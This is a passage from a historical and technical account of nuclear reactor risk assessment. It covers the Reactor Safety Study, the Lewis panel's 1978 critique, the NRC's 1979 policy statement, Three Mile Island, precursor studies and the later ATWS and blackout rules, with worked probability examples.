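These rankings include common-cause failures within other entries, as reasons why a redundant system failed as often as it did, rather than listing them separately. One example is Surry's shared diesel generator. Another is the heavy flywheel of a main coolant pump, which could break apart after a large pipe rupture and disable the low-pressure injection system needed to respond to the rupture.

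The analysts argued that they had probably not missed a shared cause of failure important enough to change the result. They started with about 130,000 conceivable accident sequences for a pressurized-water plant. Removing the physically meaningless ones left about 650, and dropping those too improbable to matter left 78. In 51 of those, the core melted after the failure of one safety system or none, and six sequences determined most of the total. A shared cause can at worst make several failures as likely as one. The group reasoned that finding another shared cause would change little because single failures already dominated the risk.

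This reasoning suits Surry, where one system often failed about once in 100 demands, but it gives less assurance about Peach Bottom. If the analysts had missed a shared cause that disabled heat removal after one shutdown in 100,000, then with ten shutdowns a year that cause alone would melt the core 10⁻⁴ times per reactor-year, more than three times the plant's calculated total. Operators would have had time to improvise, because the group expected the containment to hold for about 30 hours, but the calculated frequency depended on a very small probability that no one could test directly.

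Fire was a possible cause of this kind. The group had judged large electrical fires unimportant without calculating their frequency. Then, in March 1975, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The group used that event to estimate that fires might melt a core about 10⁻⁵ times per reactor-year. They considered their earlier judgment still valid because this was only a fifth of the frequency from all other causes, though it was more than three times the contribution of large pipe breaks at Surry.

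### Why most core melts would cause few early deaths

In about two-thirds of Surry's core melts, the fuel would sink through the concrete floor while the walls and dome stayed intact. The release would begin about ten hours after the accident started, and only 0.002 percent of the core's iodine would reach the air, compared with about 70 percent in the worst categories.

Peach Bottom's containment was much smaller than Surry's, and gas from a melting core would usually burst it. The most common release there carried about 10 percent of the core's iodine. Peach Bottom's cores would melt half as often as Surry's but release more radioactive material each time. The calculated early deaths for the two plants differed by less than the uncertainty in the calculation.

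The highest death tolls required a large release, bad weather and a crowded area downwind, all at once. The group estimated that the largest releases followed somewhat less than 10 percent of core melts, that the worst weather occurred less than 10 percent of the time, and that less than 1 percent of the sectors around reactor sites were densely populated. Multiplying these gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴,

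so fewer than one core melt in 10,000 would combine all three. About one in 170 would cause more than ten early deaths, and one in 500 more than a hundred.

| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Early illnesses | Later cancer deaths per year | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20,000 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | Less than $100 million |
| One in 1 million | Fewer than 1 | 300 | 170 | $900 million |
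| One in 10 million | 110 | 3,000 | 460 | $3 billion |
| One in 100 million | 900 | 14,000 | 860 | $8 billion |
| One in 1 billion | 3,300 | 45,000 | 1,500 | $14 billion |

The study's Executive Summary based its comparisons with other hazards on the early deaths, which leave out most of the harm. The cancers would appear roughly 10 to 40 years after the accident. If the rate in the table lasted for 30 years, an accident with a chance of one in a million would eventually kill about 5,000 people, almost none of them in the first year, and the largest accident would kill about 45,000. The group noted that these deaths would be hard to detect among the roughly 17,000 cancer deaths expected each year in an exposed population of 10 million.

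The group estimated that the uncertainty was about a factor of four either way for the number of early deaths and a factor of five for their probability. It found that meltdowns were more likely than the industry had claimed, but that most would do less damage than opponents had expected based on the unpublished update of WASH-740. Bartel reports that opponents thought the study must be wrong, because they had assumed that every meltdown would contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

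### The accident in the rules and the accidents in the risk

Concern about the largest pipe break had shaped the ECCS rule, the 125-day hearing and much of the federal research program. Wellock writes that after the China syndrome dispute, the AEC moved its safety research away from molten cores and toward tests of emergency cooling. Preventing every large break at Surry would have lowered the core-melt frequency by only about 5 percent, while halving the core melts from small leaks and transients would have lowered it by more than a third.

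The low figure for large breaks already includes the protection that the rule required, so it does not show that the rule was a mistake. Without an ECCS, every large break would melt the core, and large breaks alone would cause 10⁻⁴ core melts per reactor-year, more than Surry's entire total. The AEC also had good reason to check that the emergency water would reach the fuel. A 10 percent chance that a working ECCS could not cool the core after a large break would add about 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year. But once plants had an effective ECCS, refining the cladding calculation again would reduce risk much less than better operator training, more dependable backup power or a monthly valve test.

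Some of this advice applied only to particular plants. Small leaks needed attention at Surry, and heat removal and shutdown at Peach Bottom. A rule based on the same accident for every plant could not account for this difference.

### What the NRC changed by 1978

The NRC made limited use of these findings in its first years. Bartel writes that Levine quickly compared the study with the regulations in force in 1975 and found some too strict and others inadequate. Levine became the agency's director of research, and by 1976 he was trying to start work on filling the study's gaps. The clearest change to plants concerned the check valves. Lewis and colleagues reported in September 1978 that this problem had already been addressed at the affected reactors. It was the easiest of the main contributors to correct because it involved a few identifiable valves and a simple test.

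The broader findings had less effect. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the study's ranking of accidents was "inadequately reflected in NRC's policies". They said neither the research staff nor the regulatory staff had given enough priority to transients, small LOCAs and human error, all important contributors to risk. They doubted many of the study's absolute probabilities but thought its information about relative importance was good enough to guide research, inspection and enforcement. They also urged the NRC to bring its research and risk analysts into closer contact with the staff who licensed and regulated plants.

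The panel acknowledged that the NRC had "moved somewhat in this direction" and recommended a faster pace. One of the six sequences that dominated the risk at Surry was a prolonged loss of all alternating-current power. The NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

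## The Lewis review and the withdrawal of endorsement, 1975 to January 1979

The NRC published the final Reactor Safety Study on October 30, 1975, and praised it highly in a press release. Much of that release is reproduced in the notes to a policy statement that Joseph Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of the agency, sent to Congress. The NRC claimed in the release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the chance that a person living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. At that rate, a million people living near plants would see one such death every 5,000 years on average. The chairman at the time called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

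In the Executive Summary, the part that most of the public and most policymakers read, Rasmussen's group similarly compared early deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from cars, air travel, electrocution and hurricanes. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the group to label the reactor figures "early fatalities", but the final charts still said "fatalities". Anyone who relied on the charts would therefore have missed the later cancer deaths, which made up most of the predicted total. Reviewers had also asked the group to correct the points where the curves for other hazards changed from recorded accidents to extrapolation, but it did not.

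### The fire at Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry fire of March 22, 1975, had already raised doubts about how the study treated shared causes of failure. Lewis and colleagues called it the most serious accident at an American commercial water-cooled reactor up to that time. Human error started the fire. Builders had violated the rules for separating the cables of redundant systems, so one fire disabled equipment that analysts would have treated as independent.

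Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early in the fire. The other four failed after five and a half hours, and the operators could no longer keep the pressure low. The only pump still able to add water belonged to the control rod drives and was too small to supply enough for long. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

Rasmussen's group added an analysis of the fire to the final report and estimated that it had one chance in 300 of melting the core. One question was whether the last four valves might have failed sooner, when the core was boiling off water faster. The group assumed that the chance of failure by time t was

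1 − e^(−t/t₀),

with t₀ set at the observed five and a half hours. This gives a 63 percent chance that the valves would fail before that time. The panel objected that the valves ran on compressed air, and that they failed because their shared tank ran out after heavy use. The timing therefore depended on how often the operators had used the valves. By the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

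The panel declined to judge whether one in 300 was too high or too low, because it found few truly random elements in what had happened. It also found the accident somewhat reassuring, because operators had saved the reactor by improvising, and the study gave little credit for that ability except in its analysis of this fire.

### Congress asks for a review

The American Physical Society's study group on reactor safety, which the physicist Harold Lewis chaired in 1975, criticized the draft for underestimating the cancers that would appear years after an accident. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, held hearings on the final report in June 1976. His subcommittee's staff published a critique the following January. In March 1977 Udall asked the NRC to appoint a group that included critics to write a new summary, because he thought the existing one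 made the results look more certain and comprehensive than they were.

The NRC refused to commission a new summary, saying that the old one would still represent its authors' views. Instead, it offered an independent review of the study, the criticisms and the method, and appointed a panel of seven on July 1, 1977. Lewis, of the University of California at Santa Barbara, chaired it. Robert Budnitz of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Frank von Hippel of Princeton had served with him in the physicists' group. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven had directed reactor safety research at the AEC and then all research at the NRC. The others were Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, William Rowe of the EPA, and Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

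The panel was called independent, but it had close ties to the NRC. Saul Levine, who had managed the Reactor Safety Study, recruited Lewis, and the two redrafted the panel's charter and drew up its list of members. Budnitz took a senior post in Levine's office a month before the panel finished. But Lewis told the commissioners that they had never tried to influence the work, and the panel's severe findings support this.

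The Union of Concerned Scientists published its own critique in August 1977 and accused Rasmussen's team of dishonesty over quality assurance, the checks meant to ensure that builders follow the design. E. Gilbert, a team member, had written that the team could either collect only evidence that the checks worked or examine the defects that inspectors had found. Gilbert recommended examining the defects, but the final report omitted an extensive section on quality assurance.

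The panel found no merit in the charge of dishonesty because the team had rejected the one-sided approach, but the panel strongly disapproved of anyone having seriously considered that approach. The explanations for the omission still leave some doubt. The team said the section was not relevant to its task, whereas Gilbert told the panel that opponents could have misused the facts in it. His explanation is about public relations and has no bearing on whether defects add to risk. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the panel's report.

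### A sound method with understated uncertainty

After a year of work, the panel reported in September 1978 that combining event trees and fault trees was a sound method and a large advance on earlier ones. The trees apply ordinary logic to a plant, so the panel thought it wrong to call them fundamentally flawed. Their main limitation was that each branch allowed only success or failure. A real valve can leak, and a fire can vary in size and burn for a minute or for hours.

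The numbers were much less satisfactory. Rasmussen's group had given its core-melt probability an uncertainty of a factor of five. The panel was sure that this was too small, but it couldn't supply a better figure or even tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Weak treatment of common-cause failures tended to make the estimate too low, while cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation and the lack of credit for operators who improvise tended to make it too high. No one could measure these errors to see which was larger.

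Sparse data were one reason for the uncertainty. The group had sometimes derived a whole probability distribution from a few data points. The panel accepted failure records from other industries as the best available. It also defended the use of expert judgment, noting that the final odds at a racetrack agree closely with the results over many races. It was more worried about events such as the rupture of a reactor vessel, with which the experts had no experience.

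The panel also weakened some of the main evidence supporting the study. Rasmussen's group had presented 50 cases in which fault trees predicted failure rates to within a factor of four. In its notes on the group's replies to critics, the panel pointed out that these cases involved simple systems such as meters and switches, where the known failure rate of a single component determines the result. They gave little evidence about large systems with many connections.

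The group had then applied its results for two plants to 98 others without adding any uncertainty to account for differences among the plants. Peach Bottom, for example, had equipment that automatically stopped its recirculation pumps if the control rods failed to go in. This cut the calculated probability of a core melt after such a failure by a factor of ten. Many reactors lacked this equipment in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.

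The estimates of harm were uncertain too. The group had assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers regardless of the normal cancer rate. If radiation instead multiplies the normal rate, the predicted increase in cancers would be 1.5 times as large if the effect lasted 30 years and four times as large if it lasted for life. The group had also assumed that people with high doses would receive careful medical treatment. With minimal treatment, about three times as many would die early.

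### The control rod calculation

The panel's sharpest criticism concerned the geometric mean that Rasmussen's group had used for common-cause failures. In one calculation, the group wanted the probability that three particular neighboring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to insert. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. If the failures were independent, the probability for all three would be

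(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².

For the upper bound, the group assumed that in 1 percent of the cases in which one rod failed, all three did:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

It then took the geometric mean of the two bounds:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

The ordinary average of the same two numbers is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which the panel rounded to 10⁻⁶. The choice of average therefore changes the answer by a factor of at least 500, and nothing known about control rods favors either choice.

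The panel explained how an analyst should combine two models. Each model M gives a failure probability P(M), and the analyst assigns a degree of belief Q(M) to each. If the models cover all the possibilities and do not overlap, the combined probability is

P = Σ P(M) × Q(M).

An analyst who gives the shared-failure model even a 1 percent chance of being right gets about 10⁻⁸. To get the study's 10⁻⁹, the analyst would have to lower that chance to 0.1 percent. That would be hard to justify, since the group claimed some experimental support for the shared-failure model and the panel considered the independent-failure model absurd.

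Calling 10⁻⁹ a median does not solve the problem. If the two bounds mark the 5 and 95 percent points of a lognormal distribution, its mean is nearly 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is higher than the upper bound. Because the bounds were a million times apart, the assumed shape of the distribution determines the answer.

The panel recommended giving useful upper and lower bounds in such cases and carrying them through the rest of the calculation. It also preferred a later NRC estimate that relied on experience. The NRC staff had counted one disabled shutdown system, at the Kahl reactor in West Germany, in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would stay hidden for about two weeks, so the system would be unavailable for about

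(1/659) × (2/52) = 6 × 10⁻⁵

of the time. One event is still very little evidence. It is compatible with true rates between about one failure in 140 reactor-years and one in 13,000. But anyone can see what the estimate depends on, and a similar relay defect had turned up in tests at the Monticello plant in Minnesota before it began operating.

### Earthquakes and other shared causes

An earthquake shakes every part of a plant at once. Rasmussen's group had calculated that earthquakes added little to the risk, because at least two safety systems would have to fail before the core melted. The panel found that the group had wrongly used the geometric-mean method to estimate the probability that a pair of systems would fail together, and had neglected the number of possible pairs. A plant with ten such systems, for example, has 45 pairs, so even small probabilities can add up. A 1976 study by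 T. Hsieh and David Okrent, which allowed for errors in design and construction, had concluded that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The panel did not decide who was right and asked for a better analysis.

The panel also disputed the claim that any shared cause the group had missed would change the total very little. The group had looked for shared causes mainly in accident sequences it had already judged reasonably probable. It had discarded other sequences because they seemed to need several independent failures, but a single shared cause, such as a fire, could produce all of those failures and make such a sequence probable.

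The panel therefore advised the NRC to concentrate on the events that start such failures, because most were known and there were few enough to list. It named fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions and flying fragments, massive electrical failures, human error, floods, and storms. A regulator can require fire barriers and separate cable routes without knowing every combination of equipment a fire might disable. The approach helps less with human error, which can begin in many ways, and doesn't cover manufacturing defects like the one at Kahl.

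### The argument about completeness

The panel said it was conceptually impossible to build a complete set of event trees and fault trees, and concluded that any calculation based on them must remain open to doubt and revision. It then asked more narrowly whether the analysts had missed anything that would at least double the total risk.

The members disagreed about whether the study had missed an important accident sequence. Nobody had found one in the three years since publication, but some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. Others replied that large commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years, so precursors of any important missed accident should have started to appear. The only possible example they saw was Browns Ferry. They concluded that missing sequences might raise the risk by a small factor, but probably not by a factor of ten.

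The absence of a core melt in 300 reactor-years would not have been enough to support that conclusion, since even at ten times the study's rate there would be an 86 percent chance of seeing none. The argument depends on precursors, which should be much more common than full accidents, and on people recognizing them, which is difficult when no one has yet imagined the accident they could lead to.

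In a footnote to the panel's overall verdict, von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were far less frequent than "the limit set by experience". In another, he extended this doubt to the sum of all known and unknown accident sequences in a system as complex as a nuclear plant. He did not claim that the true frequency was high. From experience alone, which was 300 reactor-years without a melt, one could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 100 reactor-years. The study's figure was 200 times lower, and the evidence for that difference came from its analysis, including the assumption that its list of accidents was nearly complete.

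The panel's section on design defects shows why such doubts were reasonable. The wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge by twisting it in a way its designers had not foreseen and could not have predicted from a record of broken bolts. At Surry, one of the two plants in the study, some emergency pumps turned out to have less water pressure at their inlets than the manufacturer specified. An analyst who uses average failure rates for pumps assumes that the plant has installed its pumps properly.

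### A report that outsiders could not check

The complete Reactor Safety Study was almost a foot thick and had no index. Panel members who tried to trace a calculation went from the main report to one appendix and then another without reaching the final explanation. About 30 pages on common-cause failure appeared word for word in both the main report and an appendix. A second appendix cited both places but did not indicate that the text was the same.

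This mattered because nobody could test the study's overall result by experiment. Confidence in it had to come from other experts repeating the calculations, and few could. Reviewers had little time between the draft and the final version, and most qualified people worked for the nuclear industry. One company listed 45 deficiencies in the draft and found most of them still in the final report.

The panel gave an example of an error that a reader could check. Rasmussen's group had replied to concerns about groundwater by saying that a river carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water per second would dilute strontium-90 from a melted core to well below the legal limit. Elsewhere in the study, the group gave a release of more than 100 curies a day. The river carries about 32 billion liters a day, so the concentration would be

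100 / (3.2 × 10¹⁰) = 3 × 10⁻⁹ curies per liter,

or ten times the limit.

The panel blamed both sides for the poor quality of the debate. Some NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality" and defended calculations they should have dropped. Critics had buried the responsible comments under many others with no analysis or evidence. The panel also thought the Executive Summary had made matters worse by arguing, in effect, that the risk was acceptable. Reviewers then spent much of their effort on whether the country should have nuclear power, which left less for checking the probabilities.

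### The NRC statement of January 18, 1979

The commissioners accepted the panel's findings in the policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress on January 18, 1979. The statement has six main provisions.

- **Executive Summary.** The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of it.
- **Peer review.** The NRC agreed that the review of the study had been inadequate and promised to make effective review a regular part of its risk work.
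- **Accident probabilities.** Nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically, either in regulation or in public policy. The NRC no longer regarded the estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable.
- **Past statements.** The NRC would review what it had told Congress and the public about the study and correct it where necessary.
- **Parts of the study.** The staff should keep using individual parts where the data and analytical techniques were good enough.
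- **Future use.** Taking the panel's reservations into account, the NRC supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking".

The commissioners also instructed the staff to include the panel's report and the policy statement with any future copy of the study the NRC sent out. Four rules governed the use of the numbers until the staff could write fuller procedures, which were due by June 30, 1979.

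| Material | Permitted use | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The study's overall risk results | Comparing nuclear power with other hazards | Must state the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting estimates far below the values set by experience |
| PRA techniques | Ranking accident sequences or plant features that are similar enough to compare | No absolute failure probabilities for subsystems without adequate data and either a measured uncertainty or a conservative analysis |
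| The study's probabilities for particular events | Comparing alternative designs or requirements | Must consider the panel's criticisms; never the principal basis for a regulatory decision |
| The study's model of consequences | Relative comparisons | Never the primary basis for a review; no use as a basis for licensing individual sites until the NRC has refined and tested it |

The first rule adopts much of von Hippel's objection, although he had made it in a dissenting footnote.

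The preference for relative comparisons is sound because some errors affect both items equally. If an analyst's failure rate for pumps is three times too high, two accident sequences that each need one pump failure are both overstated by a factor of three, and their order stays the same. But the order can change when an error affects only one sequence. An error of a factor of 500 in the probability of a shared control rod failure would change the rank of every accident that depends on the rods relative to pipe breaks. Requiring the compared items to be similar guards against some of these errors.

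In the statement, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary and its confidence in the study's one overall number. It did not reject the whole study or probabilistic risk assessment, though people often describe the statement that way. It told its staff to keep using the study's parts, and it wanted the method used more. The panel had found that Rasmussen's group claimed too much precision, not that reactors were more dangerous than the group had estimated. Still, the overall number was what the AEC had most wanted from the study, and its loss was a serious public defeat.

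### Did the staff use the method less?

The best evidence about the study's use in licensing comes from a survey that Harold Denton, the head of reactor regulation at the NRC, completed in December 1978. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the NRC's staff (not the Lewis who chaired the review panel), sent the survey to an appeal board in a Kansas licensing case the following March. Denton reported that this use had been increasing since 1975, and his staff sorted examples of it by how far each depended on the study's numbers.

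| How the staff had used the study | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on its absolute risk figures | 2 |
| Used its absolute figures only to compare risks | 9 |
| Used its estimates to support or illustrate a conclusion | 88 |
| Changed its figures to reflect other data | 12 |
| Used its method without its figures | 47 |
| Other | 8 |

Denton thought only three uses needed another look: the review of the proposed Clinch River breeder reactor, the safety goal for accidents in which the control rods fail to go in, and an estimate concerning a plant's two redundant direct-current power supplies. In 1977 the staff had told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that a common-cause failure of both supplies would melt a core less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per reactor-year, which they called negligible beside the study's total of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The panel had found common-cause estimates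 and the total weak, so the comparison gave little reassurance.

The 88 supporting uses are harder to judge. An engineer who had already decided that a problem was minor could cite the study and feel more certain. Demetrios Basdekas, an NRC engineer, argued in November 1978 that reliance on the study had contributed to faulty decisions and misleading statements to Congress. Denton, whose own office had made many of the decisions under review, considered the staff's use of the study cautious, but he conceded that no one could tell from the written record how far it had influenced people's views.

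The survey ended before the commissioners issued their statement, so it cannot show whether use fell afterward. The instructions gave employees reasons for caution, because the staff had to review past decisions that relied on the study and office directors had to take questions about the new rules to a committee. But they also told the staff to give special attention to using risk assessment for new designs, for safety problems common to many plants, and for setting priorities in research and inspection. Any decline the statement caused had little time to appear, because the accident at Three Mile Island began ten weeks later, before the fuller procedures were due, and soon revived interest in the method.

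## Three Mile Island and the return of risk assessment, 1979 to 1998

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied feedwater, the water used to make steam, stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Every plant loses feedwater from time to time. The control rods entered the core within seconds and stopped the fission reaction, but four hours later about half of the core had melted.

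### The accident as an event tree

| Time after the start | Safety function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main feedwater keeps flowing | Failed (the initiating event) |
| 8 seconds | Control rods go in | Worked |
| 13 seconds | Relief valve closes again after releasing pressure | Failed |
| Under 1 minute | Auxiliary feedwater reaches the steam generators | Failed for 8 minutes because two valves were closed |
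| 2 minutes | High-pressure injection starts | Worked |
| 4½ minutes onward | Operators leave the injection running | Failed |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak | Worked, but too late to save the core |

The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that controls the pressure in the cooling circuit. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

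Although water was escaping, the level in the pressurizer rose because steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit and pushing water up into the tank. The operators' training had emphasized that the pressurizer must never fill completely, since a full tank has no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. They concluded that the circuit held too much water and cut back the emergency injection. The level gauge was accurate, so a second one would have misled them too. The closed feedwater valves distracted the operators but contributed little to the damage.

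Some invented numbers show why this path was dangerous. Suppose a plant loses feedwater three times a year, the relief valve opens each time, and it sticks open once in 100 openings. The plant then has a small LOCA 0.03 times a year, 30 times as often as Rasmussen's group expected from small leaks at Surry. If the operators wrongly cut off injection in one of every 20 such accidents, the core melts 1.5 × 10⁻³ times per reactor-year. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had owners of similar plants raise the pressure at which the valve opened and lower the pressure at which the reactor shut down. If that reduced the openings to 0.3 a year, the frequency of the sequence would fall tenfold, even with the same valve and crew.

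### What the Reactor Safety Study had anticipated

Rasmussen's group had ranked small leaks and operator errors among the main causes of core melts, and its event tree for transients had a branch for a relief valve that stuck open. Bartel notes that it had no sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they had misinterpreted an instrument.

The group had mostly treated human error as a failure to do something, such as resetting valves when a tank ran low. At Three Mile Island, the pumps started automatically and the operators throttled them, which analysts call an error of commission. Such errors are hard to include in a fault tree because an analyst can go through a written procedure and ask how often a crew would skip each step, but has no list of what else the crew might do.

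The group also had not studied a plant of this type. Surry's reactor came from Westinghouse and Three Mile Island's from Babcock & Wilcox, whose steam generators held much less water. These generators boiled dry within minutes of losing feedwater, so the pressure rose faster and the relief valve opened more often. The Lewis panel had criticized the group for applying results from two plants to 98 others, and at Three Mile Island the difference in design mattered.

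Bartel credits the study with correctly predicting that the plant would contain the damage. The public received very little radiation, about 1 millirem on average for the two million people nearby. But the group had assumed that a damaged core would melt completely and eventually breach the containment. At Three Mile Island the core melted partially and the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. The release was small, as the group had predicted for most core melts, but for a different reason from the one it gave.

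### The warning from Davis-Besse

Nearly the same accident had begun 18 months earlier. On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox design, lost feedwater while running at 9 percent of full power. The relief valve opened and stuck, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the injection. They closed the backup valve about 20 minutes later, when they realized that the relief valve was open, and the core was undamaged.

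Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island's second unit had the same rated power, but Three Mile Island was at 97 percent when its accident began. Its core therefore gave off roughly 11 times as much decay heat as Davis-Besse's had, and its operators had less time to find the mistake. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned in an internal memo in February 1978 that a similar event at full power could uncover and damage the core. He wanted the company to tell operators not to cut back injection until they had confirmed that the water was well below its boiling point. His advice had not reached the plants by March 1979. The NRC had also investigated the Davis-Besse event but did not warn other operators about the misleading water level.

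When the Lewis panel looked for precursors in September 1978, it saw only one possible example, the Browns Ferry fire, although the Davis-Besse incident had happened a year earlier. The panel was right to expect precursors, but its reassurance depended on someone recognizing them.

### The inquiries and the first new plant studies

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. In October 1979 the commission recommended continuing studies of the probabilities and consequences of accidents, including meltdowns. It wanted the studies to cover various small leaks and multiple failures and to pay particular attention to human error. In January 1980 an inquiry for the NRC under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin went further. It recommended that the agency rely heavily on quantitative risk analysis when reviewing designs, concentrating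 on the accident sequences that contributed most to risk.

These recommendations helped reverse a decline that had probably begun with the commissioners' policy statement of January 1979. Tom Murley, later the head of reactor regulation, recalled that the statement "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to an essay for the NRC by its historian Wellock. One official's recollection supports the view that the statement discouraged people who were supposed to keep using PRA, but it doesn't show how far use of the method fell in ten weeks. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered PRA important for licensing, requirements, new designs, and setting priorities in research and inspection.

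Research also began on the weaknesses that the Lewis panel had identified. Bartel describes an earthquake research program at Lawrence Livermore and studies of fire and human reliability at Sandia National Laboratories. A German team applied similar methods to the Biblis plant and got similar results.

The first large industry studies covered two sites near big cities: Zion, north of Chicago, and Indian Point, north of New York. The NRC was considering whether to require extra equipment there, such as filtered vents to relieve pressure in the containment. The owners hired Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, whose partner Garrick had helped define risk as a set of scenarios, and published the studies in 1981 and 1982. The analysts used each plant's own records where they could and presented families of risk curves to show their uncertainty. They also included earthquakes, fires and high winds, which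 contributed a large share of the risk at Indian Point. The NRC eventually let the plants continue without the filtered vents. The analysts had answered several of the Lewis panel's objections, but the owners had paid for the studies and had a strong interest in the outcome.

### A core-damage frequency from real events

The Lewis panel had recommended analyzing significant accident sequences and precursors as they occurred. In June 1979 a group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory began doing this for the NRC, using the reports that plant owners file when equipment fails or something unusual happens. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) described the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors.

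For each precursor they asked how close the plant had come to severe core damage. If the event was an initiating event, such as a loss of feedwater, they used an event tree to estimate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed, allowing for any that were already broken. If a safety system had been broken and nothing had called on it, they estimated how many initiating events would normally occur during that time. Suppose an auxiliary feedwater system was out of order for 360 hours, the plant loses main feedwater three times a year, and the other ways to cool the core fail once in 100 attempts. The chance of core damage was then about

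3 × (360 / 8,760) × 0.01 = 1.2 × 10⁻³.

In simplified form, adding these probabilities for all the precursors and dividing by the years of operation gives a frequency:

frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years.

Minarick and Kukielka's estimate was between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's 5 × 10⁻⁵. Much of it came from three events, which the NRC listed as Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California, where a dropped light bulb short-circuited a control panel in 1978.

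The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later called the report controversial because of this comparatively high figure. About half of the figure came from Three Mile Island. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years, so one core melt gives a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. But with only one event, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center, wrote in the report's preface that the estimate might be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high. He thought it might not differ from earlier studies by a statistically significant amount.

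His last point needs some qualification. If the true rate had been the median, 5 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one core melt in 430 reactor-years would have been about 2 percent. At 4 × 10⁻⁴, the upper bound for Surry, it would have been 16 percent. The accident was therefore good evidence against treating the median as the actual rate for American plants of the 1970s, though it did not refute the study's range.

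Many of the individual frequencies and failure probabilities that Minarick and Kukielka derived from the reports agreed with the Reactor Safety Study's medians to within a factor of ten. This is a loose standard, because multiplying three numbers that are each ten times too low gives a product 1,000 times too low. Minarick and Kukielka also found human error in 38 percent of the 52 most significant precursors.

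According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983), Cottrell described the program as a complement to the PRAs of individual plants. A precursor study can reveal a combination of events that no analyst had modeled, but only after part of it has happened and someone has reported it. A PRA can cover an accident that has never begun, if the analyst thinks of it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's next results, in *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* for 1980 and 1981, indicated a lower core-damage frequency than in the previous decade, though not all of the contributing decreases were statistically significant.

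### Rules for failed shutdowns and lost power

Regulators had argued about failed shutdowns (ATWS) since 1969. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days. Either of two circuit breakers could have released the control rods, but both stuck because their parts were worn and poorly maintained. This was the kind of common-cause failure that Epler had warned about. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time, and nobody recognized the first failure until the investigation of the second.

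The NRC issued its ATWS rule in June 1984. Pressurized-water plants had to install equipment that would start auxiliary feedwater and stop the turbine even if the normal shutdown system failed. Those from two of the three American manufacturers also needed a second way to release the control rods. Boiling-water plants needed another way to insert their control rods, a faster supply of neutron-absorbing boron solution, and automatic trips for their recirculation pumps. The new actuation equipment had to differ in design from the existing shutdown system, because an identical third breaker at Salem would probably have stuck for the same reason as the first two.

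In a station blackout, a plant loses power from both the grid and its diesel generators. The blackout rule of 1988 required each plant to withstand this for a specified time, four or eight hours for most plants. The time depended on how reliable the plant's diesels were, how many it had, how often its site lost grid power and how long the grid took to recover.

Suppose a site loses the grid once in 20 years and both diesels then fail once in 1,000 times, giving 5 × 10⁻⁵ blackouts per year. If the plant can keep its core cool for two hours and the grid stays down longer than that in 30 percent of cases, then

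frequency of core damage = 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.3 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

If larger batteries extend this to eight hours, and only 5 percent of outages last that long, the frequency falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A plant with poor diesels or a storm-prone grid needs more time to get the same result. In both rules, the NRC used probabilities to decide what to require, then wrote requirements that an inspector could check. Both rules also addressed accidents that the Lewis panel had thought the agency was neglecting.

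### The safety goals of 1986

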